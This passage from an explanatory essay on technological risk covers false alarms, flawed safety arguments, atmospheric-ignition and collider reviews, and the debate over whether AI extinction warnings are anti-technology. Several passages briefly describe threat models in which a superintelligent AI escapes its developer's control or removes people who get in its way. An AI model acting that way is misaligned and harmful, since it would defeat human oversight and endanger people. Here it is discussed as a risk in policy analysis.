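| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned food irradiation, a corn disease and swine flu. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at a US army base and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and the vaccinations led to some deaths. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic,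 but officials feared that distribution would then take too long.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Four of the 88 accusations against regulators held up, but this doesn't measure how many warnings were false. In the 32 cases judged to be either a real risk or a false alarm, four, or one in eight, were false alarms. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also mistaken, the share would rise to 15 out of 43, or 35 percent. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, for example, was unfounded and led some parents to refuse the vaccine, but it doesn't count as a false alarm because no regulator acted on it.

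Some of the undecided cases may also be false alarms, because a ban can keep people from collecting the evidence against it. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also found few false alarms about technology, since swine flu and the corn disease were natural threats.

The sociologist Allan Mazur started from warnings instead of accusations. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had listed, and used a generation of later knowledge to judge whether each warning was valid. Eighteen were valid and 13, or 42 percent, were not. Warnings from normal research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from government agents or citizens' groups, though there were exceptions, such as Rachel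 Carson, who warned about DDT as a writer and not as a working scientist. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was valid.

### Which kinds of risk have people managed well?

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson explains why some dangers are easier to deal with than others. People need to know how a technology causes harm and have the power to change how others use it. The table applies these two conditions to Parson's six types of risk, three of which societies have generally managed well.

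| Type of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar causes of harm | Good | Improves with time | Common air pollutants | Good |
| Complex systems with many safeguards | Limited | Strong | Nuclear power, airlines | Good |
| Scientific research | Very limited | Very strong | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Good so far |
| Newly discovered causes of harm | Poor at first | Weak, because industries already depend on the product | Smog, CFCs | Slow and contentious |
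| Harm that depends on how people respond | Poor | Weak | Smartphones, climate engineering | Difficult |
| Broad, loosely defined technologies | Poor | Weak | AI, nanotechnology | Difficult |

CFCs belong to one of the types of hazard that are difficult to control, even though the outcome was fairly good. Governments took 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper to reach an international agreement, partly because the chemicals were already in wide use. Scientific research is easier to control because public funders can withhold money and the researchers mostly know one another. These conditions helped biologists keep to their moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Governments can therefore wait longer for evidence about an experiment that only one laboratory can run than about a product that millions of people will soon depend on.

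Parson is cautious about calling the research cases successes. In the debates over genetic engineering and particle colliders, experts studied the danger, the work went ahead and nothing terrible happened. The studies may have been sound, but if people knew too little to judge the risk, the studies may have been little more than a formality, and the good outcome may have been luck.

### Why the record cannot settle a claim of extinction

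Every past warning of human extinction has failed to come true, but anyone alive to check would find this however great the dangers had been. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each run an experiment with a 90 percent chance of destroying the planet. About 100 survive, and historians there record that the warnings were wrong. If the experiment had been harmless, historians on all 1,000 planets would have written the same thing. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark call this an observation selection effect in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*.

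A short record of survival would be weak evidence of safety even without this effect. If humanity had faced a 1 percent annual risk of extinction since 1945, it would have had about a 45 percent chance of surviving the first 80 years. People can learn more from events that would have left someone alive to notice them, such as smaller accidents of the same kind or the destruction of another planet.

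It is also hard to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which to estimate the probability of a new one. Suppose a group of virologists warns that a new kind of experiment could cause human extinction. If the reference class is all past predictions of extinction, the warning looks almost certain to be wrong, since none has come true. If it is Mazur's 31 warnings about technology, the warning has a 58 percent chance of being valid. If it is the 1974 warning about recombinant DNA, the virologists' warning looks like a reasonable concern that will probably fade as evidence comes in.

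None of these reference classes is clearly the right one. The failed predictions of extinction include religious prophecies that have nothing in common with virology, and Mazur's valid warnings concerned ordinary health hazards. An analyst could therefore reach almost any answer by choosing the comparison. The record is a good reason to investigate when scientists describe a specific way a technology could cause harm, but analysts have to estimate the probability of extinction by studying the technology itself.

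### When the argument itself may be wrong

Experts who study a possible catastrophe sometimes report an extremely low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the experts' argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

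P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure the experts report. P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, or 10^−9. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly 10^−9 to the total risk, while the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 10^−6. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from eight to about 8,000.

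An error rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

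Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into three kinds:

- The theory may be inadequate. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats its interior.
- The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 hydrogen bomb test ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.
- The calculation may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

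Official estimates of the space shuttle's safety were wrong by a factor similar to the one in the example. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) reports that NASA managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while their engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster.

A flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. This objection holds for moderate risks, but a reported risk of one in a billion could be far too low and can barely be too high. Another worry is that some doubt will always remain. A second argument can reduce it but, like a reactor's backup pump, helps much less if a single fault can defeat both it and the first.

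The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the example it was one in 1,000, but a flawed safety proof doesn't make something dangerous. A proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world could contain a mistake, and the pencil would still be harmless. If P(X|not A) is one in a billion, the second part of the formula shrinks to one in a trillion and the experts' original figure is about right. The formula therefore matters most when there is a plausible way for the disaster to happen and the safety argument is the main reason to believe it won't.

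### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen atoms fuse, releasing energy that could heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the bomb project.

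Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, argued in a 1946 report, a year after the first test, that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Even though they chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* notes that their only concern was that the margin shrank as the temperature rose, until losses were just 1.6 times as large as gains. But this would happen only at temperatures far higher than the bombs they had in mind could reach, and a further effect would drain energy from such a large mass of hot air.

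*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes a 1959 magazine article in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone could have calculated such a number, since the 1946 report contains no probability. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the bomb project's theoretical work. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large".

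In Ord and colleagues' notation, the physicists had argued that P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument was sound, was zero, so any remaining risk came from possible mistakes in the argument. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged that the fire might spread in a more complicated way, and called further work "highly desirable". If the chance of an error was one in 1,000 and the chance of disaster after an error was the same, the total risk was one in a million, not far below Compton's limit. Bethe would have put the chance of disaster after an error much lower, because he thought no bomb could plausibly create the necessary conditions.

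Bethe's statements show that a scientist can reject a warning and still want others to check it. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said that he had never believed in the danger. But Bethe (1946) told the public that the concern was "very well taken" and called for a detailed examination. Outsiders could not examine the official argument until 1973, because the 1946 report was secret. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood checked the result with a fuller analysis. They found that even a 20-million-megaton bomb could ignite the oceans only if the water contained about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as it does.

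Baum treats the first atomic bomb test as an early case of choosing whether to risk civilisation for a large benefit. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. American leaders hoped that the bomb would end the war without an invasion of Japan, which might have killed far more people. That comparison leaves out future generations, and only a small group in one country had any say in the decision.

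### The particle collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new collider. Some people feared that the collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary atoms into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), one of the four called the safety question "absurd" and suggested that the report's purpose was to protect the laboratory's reputation.

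The reviewers made two main arguments. The first, a theoretical one, was that a disaster would require several unlikely things to be true, including that strangelets could be stable, that they could have a negative charge and that the collider could make them. The second was that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have struck the Moon at similar or higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. A group of European physicists made a similar argument from the rate of exploding stars and concluded that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was less than two in 100 million.

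Kent objected that even this limit was not reassuring, because with 6 billion people alive it was compatible with 120 expected deaths. The reviewers' most cautious limit, about one in 100,000, was compatible with 60,000 expected deaths. The European group had also written that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, but over that time their limit of two in a billion a year would allow a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth. The Brookhaven reviewers had at first described some of their limits as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but removed this wording after Kent criticised it. These figures are upper limits, though, and the actual risk could be far smaller. The reviewers said they found the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own.

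Ord and colleagues found further reasons to distrust the numbers, including the length of the European group's argument, which had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk the group was trying to rule out.

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the reviewers had overlooked the observation selection effect. People could only have observed a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets and stars to correct for this and put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. Kent then argued in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the correction contained a fundamental error. He wrote that, on Tegmark and Bostrom's assumptions, the date of the Earth's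 formation cannot be used to infer how often planets are destroyed.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine at the European laboratory CERN, was stronger because it combined several arguments. The fear this time was that the collider would make a tiny black hole. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, they said, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous black holes of this kind in the Earth. Even if that was wrong, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

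Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster in their paper, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it below 10^−40 at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify so small a number. Even if the chance of an error in the argument were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster after an error were also one in a billion, the combined probability would be 10^−18, which is 10^22 times larger.

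Ord and colleagues calculated that, for someone willing to risk 1,000 expected deaths, a safety argument with only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong would make the collider acceptable if the chance of disaster, given that the argument was wrong, was below 0.15 percent. They thought assuming this without a separate argument would be too bold. But physicists had good grounds for a much lower figure, because a disaster required several speculative ideas to be true at once and the dense stars still exist. The collider was very probably safe, although nobody could support the exact numbers.

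The reviews were weaker as a way of making decisions. The laboratories chose the reviewers, who were mostly physicists, and nobody had agreed in advance how small the risk needed to be. Kent recommends setting a limit before anyone calculates the risk and including experts with no stake in the experiment. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also suggests having a separate group look for flaws in the safety case. Ord and colleagues similarly propose that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

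### Who should have to prove what?

The most permissive rule requires anyone who warns of a harm to prove that it is real. Criminal courts put a similar burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is a serious mistake. The rule works for products such as air bags, where a few early failures can provide the proof. It worked badly for asbestos and leaded petrol, where the proof took decades, and it can't work for extinction, because the only conclusive proof would be the catastrophe.

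The strong precautionary principle puts the burden on developers instead, but someone still has to decide how safe a technology must be. Kent calculates that a collider's risk of global catastrophe would have to be below about 10^−15 a year to be consistent with existing policy on radiation, even if future generations count for nothing. If there would be a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster when the safety argument is flawed, meeting that limit would require the argument to have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed. No scientist could show that, so a strict version of this rule would forbid any experiment for which someone could describe a plausible disaster. A looser version might work, but someone would have to justify the extra risk it allows.

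The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume supports a rule close to the weak precautionary principle, which in PreventionWeb's summary applies when there is "plausible evidence of potentially serious harm". The rule would have led to earlier action on lead and asbestos. But the evidence for a swine flu pandemic in 1976 was also plausible. The rule doesn't specify how far officials should go when they respond, and in 1976 they could have stored the vaccine instead of giving it to 40 million people.

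Price proposes that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence we should need to take a risk seriously. He calls this principle "big bang, low bar" and applies it to AI, arguing that people who dismiss the risk of extinction need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. This is because wrongly dismissing the risk could do more harm than investigating it needlessly. The principle also avoids demanding proof that no one could provide. As with the rules for avoiding ruin, officials would still have to screen out far-fetched disasters, for example by asking for evidence that each step towards the harm is possible.

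The principle also leaves open what to do once people take a risk seriously. The evidence required should depend on the action proposed. Suppose a safety study costs $10 million and would prevent human extinction if the danger is real. At $10 million per life, and counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the study is worthwhile if there is more than a one in 8 billion chance that the danger is real. A delay that leads to millions of deaths needs much stronger evidence. Scientists with a plausible but unproven mechanism can therefore make a strong case for a study long before they can justify a delay.

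## Are warnings about advanced AI anti-technology?

Some critics think that people who warn about advanced AI are not really weighing evidence. In September 2026 President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Less heated critics make four claims:

- The warnings repeat an old pattern, in which people panic about a new technology and then get used to it.
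- They come from hostility to progress.
- Acting on them would forfeit large benefits.
- They serve leading AI companies, which want rules that keep out rivals.

These claims are largely independent. Delaying AI might cost many lives, for instance, even if everyone who wants a delay loves technology.

### The case against the warnings

The policy analyst Adam Thierer has developed the first claim in most detail. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. Earlier panics concerned cheap novels, comic books, films and video games. In 2004 privacy campaigners tried to stop Google's Gmail because software would scan messages to choose advertisements. Legislators did not act, people got used to the idea, and by mid-2012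 about 425 million people were using the service. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the same label to recent warnings about AI.

Thierer's alternative is "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) gives the early internet as an example of what restrictions can prevent. The rules prohibited commercial use until 1989, and hardly anyone could have foreseen the search engines, online shops and social networks that the ban was holding back. The philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle" similarly requires governments to consider the opportunities that would be lost under a restriction. It also requires measures to be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, so it could allow strict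 controls on a sufficiently dangerous technology.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the second and third claims much more forcefully in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists "existential risk" among the names used for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, and attributes belief in such ideas to resentment and bitterness. He writes that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also cites an estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create. If that holds for AI, a delay that costs developers $1 billion would cost everyone else about $49 billion.

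### What did the Luddites object to?

Critics of AI warnings often call them "Luddite". The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who was probably fictional. Many of them used machines in their own work. They objected to employers who used machinery to cut wages, replace trained workers with untrained ones and make poor-quality cloth. Their complaint was similar to that of an illustrator who objects to a studio replacing its artists with AI, but different from that of a researcher who fears human extinction.

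The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, uses "Luddite" more broadly. Its 2015 "Luddite Award" went to "alarmists" about AI, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, with 27 percent of a public vote. According to ITIF (2016), the other nominees included campaigners against genetically modified food, states that banned red light cameras, and the paper industry, which opposed electronic labels. The paper industry was presumably protecting its sales, so the list mixes self-interest with dislike of technology.

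ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. He objected that their warnings would frighten officials and the public and so erode support for AI. This prediction about their effects has not held up well, since investment in AI has grown enormously. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* objects more simply that not all innovation is good.

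### Yudkowsky and Soares on scope

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold one of the most extreme views about AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the book's website, they reply that they support nuclear power, cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them later) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

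They would also let customers who understand the dangers of a "mad invention" risk their own lives. They even think London was right to burn coal to industrialise, although the smoke gave bystanders lung cancer. They think AI is different because of its "scope". Gambling with your own life differs from gambling with your customers' lives, and both differ from gambling with the lives of bystanders or the whole species.

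This argument is partly about consent. An inventor who tests a dangerous machine alone chooses the risk, and so do well-informed customers. Bystanders don't choose it, but if some of them die, the survivors can demand compensation, change the law and share in any benefits. Human extinction would leave no survivors to do any of this. So someone who is unusually tolerant of ordinary innovation risk, as Yudkowsky and Soares are, can consistently oppose a technology that threatens everyone.

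Thierer accepts a similar exception. He notes that society lets anyone buy a hammer and expects people to learn from their accidents, but most governments ban private ownership of uranium because it could cause catastrophic destruction. He writes that prohibition may be the right answer in such extreme cases. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about principle than about whether superintelligence is an ordinary technology like Gmail or an exceptional hazard like uranium.

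### Do the warnings depend on the precautionary principle?

Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, particularly on air pollution. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Andreessen about nuclear power. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they do not advocate the precautionary principle or favor red tape or overregulation. They warn against superintelligence without relying on the principle, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone "with high probability" if development continues on its current path.

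Less extreme warnings may not need the precautionary principle either. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that is more than 800 million expected deaths, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would treat as an enormous loss. The principle matters more to people who think AI might cause a catastrophe but that nobody can say how likely one is.

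### How to recognise hostility to technology

A person's motives do not settle whether their warning is true. Someone who hates all machines could still be right about one of them. But most people cannot check the technical arguments about AI, so they have reason to ask whether the people making them would say the same about any new technology.

A general opponent of technology would probably object to many inventions, say little about how each would lead to disaster, and name no conditions for going ahead. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning came close to this in a 1990 manifesto that proudly used the name "neo-Luddite". The table compares her position with that of Yudkowsky and Soares and that of the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria in 2024.

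| | What they oppose | How the harm would happen | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glendinning | Nuclear, chemical, genetic, electromagnetic and computer technologies, and television | Various harms to health, communities and nature | None for these; prefers small-scale alternatives such as solar power |
| Mirror life scientists | Creating mirror organisms | Immune systems fail to recognise the bacteria, which spread | Convincing evidence that the risks are not severe |
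| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence | Developers cannot fully control an AI's goals, and it removes people who get in its way | A much better understanding of how to build it safely |

Yudkowsky and Soares resemble the biologists much more than they resemble Glendinning. Anyone can claim to love technology, so their past conduct is better evidence than their list of favorites. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says he spent several years trying to create AI as quickly as possible before concluding that making it safe was a separate and difficult problem. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's very hostile review of the book, gives a similar account and adds that the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, reportedly met their first big funder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute.

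Yudkowsky and Soares may be wrong about how the harm would happen, and the review criticizes several steps in their account. But critics can do this only because the two set out those steps, and a general dislike of machines would give a reviewer much less to argue with.

The weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's defense is their condition for building superintelligence. They say humanity should build it one day, after taking the time to "massively improve our understanding", but they give no test for when people understand enough. Thierer objects to precautionary rules in general because an innovator cannot prove the absence of harm, and without a test, Yudkowsky and Soares's condition could become a permanent ban in practice. The same objection applies to the biologists' condition, though people would lose far less by giving up mirror bacteria than by giving up superintelligence.

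### Does worry about AI go with dislike of technology?

Many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously but are optimistic about AI overall. If warnings about AI generally came from hostility to technology, people who worry about AI would instead tend to be pessimistic about it, and about other technologies too. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48 percent of these optimists also saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The optimists who saw this risk made up about a third of all respondents.

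The public can also be both enthusiastic and cautious. In a 2017 survey of about 28,000 people for the European Commission, 61 percent had a positive view of robots and AI, and 88 percent said that these technologies required careful management. At least 49 percent of respondents, or about four in five of those with a positive view, must have held both views, even if the other 12 percent all had a positive view.

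Neither survey compared fear of extinction with attitudes to nuclear power, vaccines or other technologies, so neither can show how closely the two are related among the general public. Wanting careful management is also much milder than fearing extinction. But the survey of researchers shows that serious worry is common among people who chose to work on AI and expect it to be beneficial.

### The benefits of going ahead

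The claim about lost benefits is stronger than the claim about hostility because it is partly true on almost any view. If AI would find cures sooner, some people will die because of a delay. Yudkowsky replies that superintelligence would kill everyone, including these people. He adds that people could still build superintelligence later, and that biomedical research could continue in the meantime using AI designed for narrow tasks.

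The first part of this reply works only if the danger is large. If we count only people alive today, a delay that causes five million deaths is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 1,600. If the danger is smaller than that, Andreessen would be right that the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. His word "murder" does not help us estimate how large the danger is. If developers commit murder when they fail to build something that would save lives, they surely also commit it when they build something that kills people.

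It may also be harder to keep the benefits of narrow AI than Yudkowsky suggests. The same general-purpose models can help with medicine, programming and many other tasks, so a rule against making them more capable would affect all these uses. Preventing only superintelligence could therefore still require broad restrictions. According to Reason, the book proposes government oversight of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips, and criminal penalties for some research. The review calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and says it would block a technology that is already improving health and productivity.

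### Do the warnings serve the largest AI companies?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Safety rules can help large companies because many of the costs are fixed. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it, but a start-up with $10 million spends half.

US officials have repeatedly charged that warnings about advanced AI are anti-technology. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the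 Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a vision of permissionless innovation.

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, responded that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

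The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. He and his podcast co-hosts linked the wider alarm to the coming elections and to competition from open-source models, which other developers can download and modify. By October, critics were saying that the push for safety rules was meant to sideline US companies that favor such models (Hallas, 2026, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*).

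Companies have an interest in the rules that govern them and their rivals, but an interested party can still be right. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers wanted legal shops to close so they could sell more themselves. The bootleggers' profits were a good reason to look closely at the law, but they didn't show whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

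The details of a rule are therefore better evidence of capture than the motives of its supporters. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to large developers. The start-up in the example would escape those duties, so the law does not look like a scheme to drive it out of business. A rule that required a licence for every model, or banned open releases, would do much more to protect the leading companies. In *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future asks for strict rules that do not harm open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

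Capture also cannot explain where the warnings came from. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) points out that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, long before there were AI companies to protect. Some people who warn about AI today also criticize the companies. Ball reports that Coxon left Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and Fight for the Future says people cannot trust the industry to regulate itself.

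Governments can also take AI safety seriously without opposing the technology. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of Chinese leader Xi Jinping, whose government is investing heavily in AI.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another group of critics has little sympathy for either Andreessen or Yudkowsky. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of extinction a "highly convenient" way for executives to avoid addressing the harm their products already do. She finds it suspicious that executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms grew. Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists too readily assume the people who build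 AI know best. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss economic and social disruption.

These critics are not hostile to technology in general, and some of them want more regulation of AI. Ball is right that building AI does not make someone an expert on everything it might do. But whether a danger is real does not depend on whether it distracts people from other problems, and there is some evidence that warnings about AI catastrophe do not distract them. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

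The experiments measured what people thought after reading short texts, so they cannot show how legislators divide their time. A parliament that spends a year on extinction risk may well neglect discrimination or surveillance. But some measures address both kinds of risk. A requirement to report serious incidents, for example, could reveal a biased system as well as one that had escaped its developer's control.

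### Anti-tech extremism

A few people have gone beyond criticism to violence, which officials call anti-tech extremism. In the best-known example, which predates modern AI, the American mathematician Theodore Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. In a published manifesto, he demanded the destruction of the whole industrial system. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he wanted to get rid of nearly all modern technology.

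Experts disagree about what encourages such violence today. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Reason warns instead that predictions of human extinction invite terrorism, although it notes that Yudkowsky and Soares tell desperate readers that violence would not work. Both concerns are plausible, and the two effects may reinforce each other. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone and that no law can stop it has less reason to protest lawfully. People who warn about AI can reduce this danger by rejecting violence clearly and often, and governments can help by taking their warnings seriously instead of calling them a hoax.

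## Is advanced AI an ordinary technology?

Thierer and Yudkowsky both accept that a few technologies need strict control, so an important question is whether advanced AI is one of them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that it is not. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025. The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years.

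Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything. Their central claim is that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, and that people do so slowly enough for society to correct its mistakes. They present this as the median outcome and leave out military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the most likely future without showing that AI is an ordinary risk. A nuclear reactor runs without a meltdown in a typical year, but governments license reactors because of what might happen in a much worse one. The AI Futures Project objects to their exclusion of military AI because the US armed forces depend on models from the same companies as everyone else. A government that fears falling behind a rival may therefore be reluctant to restrict those companies.

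### How quickly does AI spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of an AI method from the building of products, the decision to use them, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

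The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may need months of meetings to buy a sepsis tool, but any of its doctors can open a chatbot on a phone. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

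In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures combine very different uses. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

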